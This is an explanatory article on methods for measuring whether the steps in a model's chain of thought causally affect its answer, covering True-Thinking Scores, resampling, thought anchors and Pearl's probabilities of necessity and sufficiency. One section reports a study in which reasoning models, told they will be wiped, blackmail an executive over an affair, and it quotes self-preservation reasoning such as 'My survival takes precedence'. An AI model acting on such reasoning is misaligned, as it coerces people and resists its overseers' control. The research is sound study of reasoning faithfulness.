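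In one of their examples, equal triangles are cut off the corners of a 10-inch square to leave a regular octagon, and the model has to find the length of the octagon's sides. The chain reaches 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. The model then writes that it will compute this more accurately, gets 4.1421356, and rounds it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005.

As expected, the check has no effect in the original context, where the model has already written 4.14. The corrupted context is more informative. Zhao and colleagues report that for these low-scoring checks, changing the numbers in earlier steps could always turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when the check contained enough information to correct it. In Maya's example, this would mean that the model reads a line correctly calculating the change as 3 but still gives the wrong change from the corrupted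 step 4.

This is good evidence that such checks don't protect the model against earlier mistakes, but weaker evidence that the model ignores them. Because each sentence counts as a separate step, testing the last sentence of the octagon check means corrupting the check's other sentences too, as part of the context. The sentence giving 4.14 then conflicts with many other numbers in the context, and a careful human reader might also discount it.

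About 88% of the self-verification steps in the Qwen model, and 79% in Nemotron, scored 0.005 or more. This threshold is low, since a step meets it if altering the step changes the probability of y* by an average of at least half a percentage point. Some aha moments are fake by this measure, which answers the question in the paper's title, but these results don't show that most are.

### Larger models

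A 2026 revision of the paper extends the tests to eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. The first version covered only small models, which Zhao and colleagues had named as a limitation. On MATH, a little over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a leading open model, have a TTS of 0.005 or less.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on the models' answers, and that removing half of the steps hardly reduces performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the four researchers, warns in the article that written reasoning steps "may not be linked to the final output".

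The two versions of the paper support somewhat different conclusions. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the majority of steps were decorative, and they emphasised the small shares of steps scoring above 0.3 and 0.7. The revision emphasises the share scoring at or below 0.005, which is a minority for Kimi-K2.6. Both findings can be true of the same chain, because a step that scores 0.05 is above the stricter cutoff for decorative steps but far below 0.3. The dataset also changed from AIME to MATH, so these numbers cannot show whether larger models use more of what they write.

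### A replication with different models

Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)* attempts to repeat the measurements with Tinker, the company's service for training and running open models. It tests three models on 50 problems each, all from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The replication uses the same offsets and four measurements as the original study but differs from it in several ways.

| | Zhao and colleagues, first version | Thinking Machines |
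|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) |
| Steps | Sentences | Passages split at numbered items and at words such as "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" |
| Cue for the answer | "The final result is", inside the reasoning | A boxed final answer, after closing the reasoning |
| Answer scored | The model's own answer | The correct answer |
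| Probability | Confidence in y* | Joint probability of all the tokens in the answer |

The results are below, next to the figures for the original Qwen model.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (original study) | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per problem | – | 31.7 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| Mean TTS | about 0.03 | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.144 |
| Steps at 0.7 or above | 2.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
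| Steps at 0.3 or above | 6.4% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Steps at 0.005 or below | – | 59.3% | 55.1% | 35.1% |
| Self-verification steps at or below 0.005 | 12% | 56.5% | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Problems solved | – | 58% | 60% | 70% |

Thinking Machines concludes that the central claim holds. In all three models, a few steps still have large effects and many have almost none, despite the changes in models, problems and wording.

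The company also concludes that larger models write fewer decorative steps. This conclusion rests on only three models from two families, and chain length explains much of the difference. Multiplying the shares by the number of steps gives about 1.8 steps per problem at 0.3 or above for Qwen3.5-4B, 3.0 for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The models therefore have similar numbers of influential steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1 writes only about 4 near-zero steps per problem, compared with 19 for Qwen3.5-4B.

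Scoring the correct answer instead of the model's own makes a larger difference than the other changes. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in Maya's problem and ends by answering 5. Zhao and colleagues would ask which steps led it to 5. The replication measures the probability of the correct answer, 3, which may be close to zero throughout, so no edit can lower it much and every step appears decorative. Thinking Machines reports that problems with wrong answers tend to have near-zero scores at every step, and suggests this is because the model never finds a workable approach. But scoring the correct answer could produce the same near-zero scores even if the model followed its faulty reasoning at every step.

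This could affect the totals considerably, because the models failed on 30% to 42% of the problems. As a rough guide, if every step in the failed problems scored near zero and their chains were of average length, the decorative share among the solved problems would be about 30% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Qwen3.6-27B and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The true figures are probably between these and the published ones. Some of the failures may also come from the recipe's default limit of 4,096 tokens, which could have cut off longer chains before the model reached an answer. Zhao and colleagues allowed the maximum length for each model to avoid this.

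The replication also contains a useful example of how a random edit can go wrong. In a problem about how many numbers below 100 are divisible by 3, 5 or 7, Qwen3.5-4B writes

(33 + 19 + 14) − (6 + 4 + 2) + 0,

and the program changes this to

(30 + 16 + 17) − (5 + 2 + 0) + −2.

Both expressions equal 54, the correct answer. A model that worked through the altered step would still reach 54, so the step would score as though the model had ignored it. This won't happen often with a single number, because any offset changes the value. With seven numbers added and subtracted, the offsets cancel by chance about one time in fifteen.

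### How splitting the text changes the result for checks

The two studies differ most on self-verification, where the shares are 12% and 21% in the original and 36% to 57% in the replication. Thinking Machines thinks the likely cause is how each study divides the text. A sentence can contain both a cue and the calculation that follows it, while splitting at words like "Wait" can leave "Wait, let me re-check" as its own step. That step has no numbers, so the program deletes it, and the answer stays the same.

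How the experimenter divides a chain into steps can change how much of its self-verification counts as decorative, even when the model and the text stay the same. Line 5 of Maya's chain is "Wait, let me check: 20 − 12 = 8, and 8 − 5 = 3". As a single step, it has an invented score of 0.325, so none of the self-verification in the chain is decorative. If the experimenter separates the cue ("Wait, let me check") from the sum, the cue might score 0 and the sum 0.325, which would make half of the self-verification decorative.

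The explanation is plausible, but Thinking Machines didn't test it by running the same chains with both methods. It also can't be complete, because a model often puts a full stop after "let me re-check", so splitting the chain by sentence would isolate that cue as well. The different models and the scoring of correct answers may also have raised the share.

A comparison within the replication is more reliable, since it uses a single method. Self-verification steps were decorative about as often as steps in general: 56.5% against 59.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, 54.7% against 55.1% for Qwen3.6-27B, and 36.3% against 35.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. With only 113 to 137 self-verification steps per model, these differences are well within chance, so such steps seem to be about as influential as the rest of the chain.

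### Routes that take several steps

In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues describe their method as greedy and approximate. They say it may miss some causal pathways and doesn't try to reconstruct the full network of dependencies between steps. They recommend using the scores to find representative examples of influential and decorative steps, and advise against treating the scores as a definitive account of the model's internal reasoning.

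One of the decorative steps on their project page shows a kind of pathway the method could miss. A model has to find 20% of 50% of 80. It gets 8, then starts to verify this another way by multiplying the percentages: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This step scores below 0.005. In the original context, the model already has the answer, so the step isn't needed. In the corrupted context, the step still doesn't give the answer, because the experimenter cuts the chain before the model multiplies 0.1 by 80.

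The second route as a whole is an "or" step, since it leads to 8 independently of the first. But it consists of "and" steps, each of which needs the others. Testing them one at a time can give a score near zero in both contexts, even if the complete route would have led the model to the right answer despite an earlier mistake. An experimenter could avoid this by treating the whole route as a single step, corrupting only what came before it and forcing the answer after its last line.

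## The view that the model should rewrite its own reasoning

In the tests described so far, the experimenter usually supplies the altered text and decides when the model must answer. Researchers who favour resampling leave both to the model. They cut the chain just before a step and let the model write another step and continue until it reaches an answer. They repeat this many times and compare the answers with those the model reaches when the original step stays in place.

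This view starts from the fact that reasoning models normally draw each token at random from their own probabilities, so one question can lead to many different chains. Maya's four steps are one sample. On another run, the model might subtract the cost of the pens from 20 dollars first, or make a mistake and then correct it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one chain is too little evidence for a causal explanation, and that researchers should study the distribution of chains a model could have written.

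On this view, a step should be compared with what else the model might have written at that point. To judge whether a driver's left turn mattered, someone would usually compare it with turning right or going straight on. A model is unlikely to write 12 + 5 = 19 itself, so its response when that line is inserted may reveal little about how it normally reasons.

The later text also needs to be able to change, because many steps affect the answer only through what the model writes next. A plan to convert a number to decimal doesn't contain the answer, but it leads to calculations that do. If the experimenter alters the plan but keeps the old calculations, the model can still read the answer from them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from altering single steps while leaving the rest of the chain intact, and attributes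 them to this kind of redundancy.

### Sampling other sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, treat each sentence as a step and measure its importance as follows.

1. They cut the chain just before the sentence s and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each of these runs, or rollouts, starts with a new sentence in place of s.
2. They use a small language model to turn the old and new sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculate how similar the lists are. They keep the runs whose new sentence has a similarity below 0.8. This was the median, so about half of all replacements count as different.
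3. They compare the final answers in those runs with the final answers the model gives when it continues from just after s.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

importance(s) = D_KL(p' ‖ p) = Σ p'(a) ln[p'(a)/p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of the final answer a with the original sentence s, p'(a) is its probability when a sentence with a different meaning replaces s, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose the model answers 3 in 90% of runs and 5 in 10% with the original sentence, but 3 in 40% and 5 in 60% with the replacement. The importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the two distributions were the same, the importance would be zero.

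Bogdan and colleagues applied this to ten correct and ten incorrect solutions to MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, then repeated the analysis with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In both models, sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty had more effect on the final answer than sentences that calculate something or recall a fact, although these last two types make up 53% of the sentences. The researchers call the most influential sentences "thought anchors".

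In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits, or bits, are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit normally takes four bits, so the model first arrives at 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. Its chance of eventually answering 19, which had been falling since sentence 6, now rises sharply. The model doesn't reach 19 until about 30 sentences later, and it doesn't explain what was wrong with 20 until sentence 66. Bogdan and colleagues report that forcing the model to answer immediately misses the importance of sentence 13.

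Twenty chains per model is a small sample, and the estimates are least reliable for calculations. After "12 + 5 =", a model will write 17 nearly every time, so very few of the 100 replacements differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten such replacements. But this probably doesn't explain why calculations scored low. KL divergence can't be negative, so random noise tends to raise it, and calculations should have had the most noise.

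### A signed version

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticise KL divergence because it doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. The divergence can also be large when only the probabilities of wrong answers change. If the reference answer, "3", keeps a probability of 0.90 while "5" falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and "8" rises from 0.01 to 0.09, the divergence is 0.18.

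They use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage, which looks much more like an ATE. Writing P_end for the probability of an answer when the model continues freely to the end, the advantage of a step is

A = P_end(y*|C,s) − P_end(y*|C).

In one geometry problem, a model writes two sentences that look equally important. When it writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, its chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. When it later writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

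The second term of the formula covers everything the model might write after C, including s itself. If the model writes a step equivalent to s with probability q, then P_end(y*|C) is a weighted average of the results with s and with a different step s'. Substituting this into the formula gives

A = (1 − q) × [P_end(y*|C,s) − P_end(y*|C,s')].

Suppose a step raises the probability of the answer by 0.80 compared with a different step, but the model would have written it anyway with probability q = 0.95. Its advantage is then only 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage, and they consider this correct because such a step doesn't make the outcome more predictable. But a reader who wants to know whether the answer depends on the step needs the 0.80. The similarity filter in *Thought Anchors* is meant to estimate this effect, which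 is why it works poorly when q is close to 1.

### Total and direct effects

Resampling measures a total effect, which includes every route from a step to the final answer. The step may change the answer directly or by changing what the model writes in between. If L stands for a possible continuation, then

P_end(y*|C,s) = Σ P(L|C,s) × P(y*|C,s,L),

where the sum runs over all continuations. Replacing s can change both factors. An experimenter who alters a step and forces an answer at once sets L to nothing, so the first factor disappears. What remains is the direct effect of the step on an answer given at that point.

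The two effects can be very different for the same step. In Maya's problem, changing the total in step 3 has a large effect when the model has to answer immediately. If it can continue reasoning, it may correct the false sum 12 + 5 = 19.

The reverse can happen with a plan. Suppose the model prices all five items at 3 dollars and then writes, "The notebook has its own price, so I should add it separately." In the alternative sentence, it goes on to subtract 15 from 20. Here are invented probabilities of "3" for both steps.

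| Step | Forced answer: original, altered | Direct effect | Free continuation: original, altered | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is 12 + 5 = 17" | 0.92, 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.02 |
| "I should add it separately" | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90, 0.35 | 0.55 |

The direct effect makes step 3 look essential and the plan look decorative, while the total effect does the opposite. Both could be accurate because they describe different outcomes, so a disagreement between a True-Thinking Score and a resampling score doesn't show that either is wrong.

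The table uses the same altered text for both outcomes, but in practice the methods also differ in how that text is produced. An experimenter could insert a handwritten step and let the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did with mistakes generated by another model, or resample a step and then force an answer.

Resampling can also show which later steps a total effect passes through. Bogdan and colleagues measure the effect of one step on another as the difference in how often a later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appears when an earlier sentence stays and when the model replaces it. In a problem about page numbers, the model calculates a difference of 89 and then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raises the chance that the model will go through its steps again by 32 percentage points. The final answer was still wrong, so a test of whether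 the final answer was correct could easily have missed this effect.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested whether the source of an inserted sentence matters when a model is making a decision. They adapted a fictional scenario from Anthropic in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. A variant tests for whistleblowing, in which the model reports the affair to someone else.

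Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model's reasoning in a different context. They call all three kinds "off-policy", meaning that the model wouldn't plausibly have written them at that point. For comparison, they sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

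The off-policy sentences mostly had close to zero effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing, and the direction of the effect varied. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some reduced the rate by 100%. The pattern was similar whether the sentences were inserted at the five most influential points of the chain or at random ones. In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

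They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the middle category and includes a further test on MATH problems.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | MATH: ignored | MATH: plan changed |
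|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored resampled sentences about half as often as other inserted sentences, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them.

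The resampled and handwritten sentences also differed in how specific they were, which may explain part of the difference in effect. One resampled expression of doubt, "However, that's speculative", referred to a particular idea in the line before. A handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go almost anywhere. Resampling can also supply doubt only at points where the model sometimes generates it, and the model may have been closer to changing its conclusion at those points.

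On MATH problems, models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context. Resampled sentences still had a slightly higher average local effect, 3.84 on a five-point scale against 3.49 for handwritten ones. But the result from decision tasks doesn't fully hold in mathematics, where Zhao and colleagues make their edits.

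### Ideas that come back

The most obvious objection to resampling is that the model can write the same content again. Suppose Maya's chain includes a check of the total. If the experimenter removes the check and the model adds it two lines later, the answer won't change, and the check will seem unimportant. The similarity filter doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the first replacement sentence.

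Macar and colleagues respond by following the idea through the chain. They resample from the original sentence and search the new text for the sentence that matches it most closely. If the similarity is above the median, they move to that sentence and resample from there. They continue until the idea no longer appears or they reach a set limit. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears.

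They then calculate a stricter measure of importance, called "counterfactual++":

importance++(s) = D_KL(p'' ‖ p).

The distribution p'' comes only from runs in which neither the replacement sentence nor any later sentence resembles s. The measure therefore compares chains that include the idea in s with chains that lack it from that point on.

Macar and colleagues took 20 chains ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in every model, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes that starts near 50%, this is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points.

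Sentences that formed a plan scored higher on both measures. All the categories had seemed about equally influential on the ordinary measure of importance, so following each idea through the chain of reasoning changed the conclusion. Macar and colleagues infer that models reached the decision to blackmail by noticing they had leverage and making a plan, and that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations. They describe this as a null result and don't claim that it rules out self-preservation inside the model.

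The high scores for plans are harder to interpret. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without first planning to, so runs without such a plan will mostly be runs without blackmail, whatever turned the model away from it. Selecting runs by what happens after the treatment can bring back the confounding that the intervention removed. Repeated resampling reduces this problem, because the researchers redirect a run when the idea returns instead of discarding it, but it doesn't make a plan independent of the act it describes. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, since a model can easily threaten someone without writing about its own survival.

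### The cost of many samples

Resampling takes a lot of compute. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) calculates that running N rollouts from every token of a chain of T tokens requires about NT²/2 new tokens. For a chain of 10,000 tokens and 100 rollouts, that is 5 billion. If the same chain has 200 sentences and is resampled only at the start of each one, the average rollout is about 5,000 tokens long, and the total falls to 100 million. The True-Thinking Score needs 800 short forced answers for this chain.

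Even then, small effects are hard to detect. Du and colleagues use 50 rollouts at each point and look for effects above 0.1. When the true probability is near 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.1, which equals that threshold. To reduce this noise, they assume that the probability stays flat for stretches of the chain and jumps at a few points, which lets them pool rollouts from neighbouring steps. With this method, they found that about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B very likely had an effect above 0.1. Zhao and colleagues also found few influential steps, although the two studies measure different effects.

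Macar and colleagues accept that the compute required makes resampling better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. They suggest choosing in advance which positions to resample. In an experiment where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, they generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Each estimate therefore averages over many chains, which makes it closer to Holland's average effect than a score for one step in one chain is.

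Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, estimates how each part of a chain affects the probability of later parts. This method takes less computation, because the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. But it scores existing text, so it can't show what else the model would have written.

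### A different alternative for each step

Another objection is that resampling changes some steps more than others. The model might replace a plan with a new approach, but replace a calculation with a longer version of the same one. A ranking of the two steps then depends partly on how much freedom the model had at each point.

Defenders can reply that no single alternative would suit every step, and that adding 2 to a year also means something different from adding 2 to an exponent. Resampling at least chooses the alternative by a consistent rule. Like Imbens and Rubin's example of drawing at random from a packet of aspirin, it draws at random from the sentences the model might write, weighted by how often the model would write them. The effect is an average over those sentences, and it describes the model's ordinary behaviour.

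The choice of baseline can still change the result greatly. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a point in a chain with starting the problem again, giving both the same total computing budget. Only 1 of 178 cases had an existing chain with value that a fresh start couldn't reproduce. A step may therefore be much better than what the model would otherwise have written next, even though the chain containing it is no better than a new attempt.

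If the model writes "12 + 5 = 17" in all 100 samples, resampling can't show what it would do with a wrong total. Someone who wants to know whether the model reads the total from step 3 or works it out again has to change the number by hand. Defenders of the rule can say that this hardly matters, since the model won't produce a wrong total.

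## Whether the two comparisons measure necessity and sufficiency

Zhao and colleagues describe the intact-context effect as a test of necessity and the corrupted-context effect as a test of sufficiency. Neither effect matches Pearl's exact definitions of necessary and sufficient causes. This matters in practice because a step can have a tiny effect in the original context and still be sufficient in Pearl's sense.

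### Pearl's three probabilities

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a cause X and an outcome Y, each of which either occurs or doesn't. Y_x is the outcome a unit would have with the cause, and Y_x' is the outcome it would have without it. They define three quantities:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y_x' false | X true, Y true), applies to cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
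- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y_x true | X false, Y false), applies to cases where neither occurred. It is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y_x true, Y_x' false), applies to all cases. It is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and wouldn't occur without it.

A court deciding whether a chemical caused a worker's illness asks about the probability of necessity (PN), while a health official considering what the chemical might do to people who are still healthy asks about the probability of sufficiency (PS).

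The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can differ widely. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical simulation of online discussions in which 30% of threads turn into severe harassment without an automated calming reply, and 8% do with it. The ATE of leaving out the reply is therefore 0.22. Assuming that leaving it out never prevents harassment, PN is 0.22/0.30 = 0.73, meaning that 73% of the threads that turned into severe harassment without the reply would not have done so with it. PS is 0.22/0.92 = 0.24, meaning that leaving out the reply would have led to severe harassment in 24% of the threads that stayed civil with it.

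In a chain of thought, X is true when the model reads the original step, and Y is true when it answers y*. The experimenter chooses which version the model reads, and under that condition Tian and Pearl show that PN and PS are both rescaled versions of PNS:

PN = PNS / P(y*|s)

PS = PNS / [1 − P(y*|s')]

### The range of values that fit the data

The check in Maya's problem is "20 − 12 = 8, and 8 − 5 = 3". In the corrupted context, the invented probability of "3" was 0.70 with the original check and 0.10 with the altered one. Each time the model samples a forced answer, it would give one answer with the original check and a possibly different one with the altered check. Each of these answers may or may not be "3", so there are four kinds of draw. The two probabilities don't determine how common each kind is, and the table shows the two extremes.

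| When the model answers 3 | Smallest PNS | Largest PNS |
|---|---|---|
| With either check | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only with the original check | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Only with the altered check | 0 | 0.10 |
| With neither | 0.30 | 0.20 |

PNS is the second row. In both columns, the second row minus the third is 0.60, which is ATE(0). PNS therefore equals the ATE if the third row is zero, meaning that altering the step never helps the model reach y*. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Without it, the data only give a range:

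max[0, P(y*|s) − P(y*|s')] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y*|s), 1 − P(y*|s')]

For the check, PNS lies between 0.60 and 0.70. Dividing by 0.90 puts the probability of sufficiency (PS) between 0.67 and 0.78, so ATE(0), at 0.60, is below the lowest possible PS. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

The other column below applies the same bounds to the original context, where the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90. Zhao and colleagues don't make this comparison; it is calculated from the invented figures.

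| | Original context | Corrupted context |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| PNS | 0.05–0.10 | 0.60–0.70 |
| PN | 0.05–0.11 | 0.86–1 |
| PS | 0.50–1 | 0.67–0.78 |

In the original context, the check has a probability of sufficiency (PS) of at least 0.50. With the altered check, the model gives an answer other than 3 in only 10% of draws, but the original check would correct at least half of those answers. In the corrupted context, which is supposed to test sufficiency, the check has a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 0.86. The two tests differ in the text around the step, whereas Pearl's necessity and sufficiency differ in which draws they consider, so we can ask about either one in either context.

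Zhao and colleagues may mean "sufficient" in the ordinary sense, that the step can lead the model to the answer without help from earlier steps. The natural measure of that is P(y*|C',s), the 0.70 above, but ATE(0) subtracts from it the probability of reaching the answer with the altered step. If the two probabilities were 0.98 and 0.60, the original step would almost guarantee the answer and PS would be at least 0.95, yet ATE(0) would be only 0.38. A strong model could easily produce such figures because it can often work out the answer from the question alone, so a low ATE(0) doesn't show that a step is insufficient.

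Monotonicity is also a poor assumption for a whole chain. When Maya's model wrongly wrote a total of 18, altering that line raised the probability of "3" from 0.20 to 0.35. The alteration must therefore have helped in at least 15% of draws, which monotonicity rules out. Goyal and colleagues note that without monotonicity their formulas for PN and PS become lower bounds, and they suggest examining how effects vary from case to case to find where the assumption fails.

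An experimenter could try to narrow the range by using the same random number to pick the answer in both runs, but the result would then depend on how the sampling software orders the answers. One sampler might always list "3" first and choose it whenever the random number is below its probability. In the corrupted context, numbers below 0.10 would give 3 with either check and numbers from 0.10 to 0.70 would give it only with the original, so PNS would be 0.60. Another sampler might list answers from most to least probable. The original check would still give 3 for numbers below 0.70, but if the altered check led the model to put 0.90 on a single wrong answer, "3" would come last and be chosen only for numbers above 0.90. No number would then give 3 in both runs, and PNS would be 0.70.

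The model and its probabilities are identical in these two cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of a system's causal structure can narrow the bounds. Here the missing knowledge is how the software orders its list, and learning this would not help us understand reasoning. The ATE is therefore the more meaningful number for a single sampled answer. The ambiguity disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer. An experimenter can then find PNS over a set of problems by counting how often altering the step changes the answer from y* to something else.

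### Estimating PNS to shorten a chain

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity to decide which steps to remove. It defines the sufficiency of the whole chain as the probability that inserting the chain would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. The necessity of a single step is the probability that a correct answer would have become wrong if someone had altered the step and the model had rewritten the rest of the chain. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the original chain gives the correct answer and the rewritten chain doesn't.

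Their main lemma says that if the original chain always leads to the correct answer, then

PNS = 1 − P(correct answer | altered step and rewritten continuation).

If the model always succeeds with the original step, the last two rows in the table of draws are zero, so altering the step can never help and the two bounds are equal. PN, PNS and the ATE are then equal too.

The procedure works as follows.

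1. They check that the full chain gives the correct answer, and stop if it doesn't.
2. They take each step in turn and generate an alternative with a different meaning.
3. A model continues from the alternative several times. Its new steps must also differ in meaning from the original ones, much as in the stricter measure of Macar and colleagues.
4. Another model scores each new chain for coherence and logic as well as for its answer.
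5. They subtract the average score from 1 and keep the step if the result is above a threshold.

The result only approximates PNS. The scores in step 4 measure more than whether the answer is correct, and a chain can pass the check in step 1 without always leading to the correct answer. Suppose a chain gives the correct answer 70% of the time and happens to pass, while the rewritten chains are correct 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.90, but PNS can't be higher than 0.70. The error is probably small in most cases, because a full chain usually includes its answer.

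The table gives results for the version in which a reasoning model writes the chain and an ordinary model writes the alternatives. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Chain written by | Task | Steps, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| | CommonsenseQA | 17.8 → 7.4 | 83.2% → 88.0% |
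| | MATH-500 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| | AIME | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 6.7 → 3.2 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| | CommonsenseQA | 7.6 → 3.1 | 87.1% → 94.9% |
| | MATH-500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| | AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

The chains became much shorter without losing accuracy, which means many of the deleted steps weren't needed. The gains in accuracy are less informative, because the procedure uses the correct answer to decide what to keep.

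Yu and colleagues also trained three small models on 1,229 shortened chains that people had checked. DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.6% to 91.7% with fewer than half as many steps, whereas training on the full-length chains gave 82.8%. But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did better after training on the full-length chains (81.6%) than on the shortened ones (78.2%). None of these experiments compares the method with deleting the same number of steps at random, so they support shortening chains more than this estimate of PNS.

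In the revised version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues say that this method corresponds to ATE(1) because it leaves the earlier steps unchanged. Both measures do leave those steps unchanged, but the outcomes they use are different. ATE(1) is based on an answer the model has to give immediately, while Yu and colleagues let the model write the later steps again, so they measure a total effect. The invented figures given earlier for Maya's problem show how much the results can differ. Altering "The total is 12 + 5 = 17" gave an ATE(1) of 0.62, but the model recovered in 94% of free continuations, so the formula of Yu and colleagues gives 0.06. For the plan to add the notebook separately, ATE(1) was 0.01 and the formula gives 0.65.

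Like ATE(1), this method gives a near-zero score to an "or" step such as Maya's check, so the procedure would delete the step. That is the intended result for someone who wants a shorter chain.

### A model that reads its values from the text

A simplified case makes it easier to see what the two effects measure. Suppose the language model reads values from the text, never corrects them, and answers y* with a probability of either 1 or 0. It answers y* when the context and the step are both intact, and doesn't when both are wrong. The answer can then depend on them in four ways. This table follows from the definitions of Zhao and colleagues but doesn't appear in their paper.

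| The answer needs | C, s | C, s' | C', s | C', s' | ATE(1) | ATE(0) | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Context or step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two effects together tell all four cases apart, which ATE(1) alone can't do.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks make the same two comparisons in activation patching. They run a model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copy the internal activity of one component from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components, A and B, that feed into a third. If the third needs both A and B, corrupting either one in the clean run changes the output, but restoring either one in the corrupted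 run doesn't. If either one is enough, the results are reversed. Similarly, ATE(1) measures the effect of corrupting one sentence in a clean run, and ATE(0) measures the effect of restoring one sentence in a corrupted run.

The words "necessary" and "sufficient" cause confusion in that field too. A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs corrupting a clean run with "or" and restoring a corrupted run with "and". Heimersheim and Nanda pair them the other way around, which matches the truth table above.

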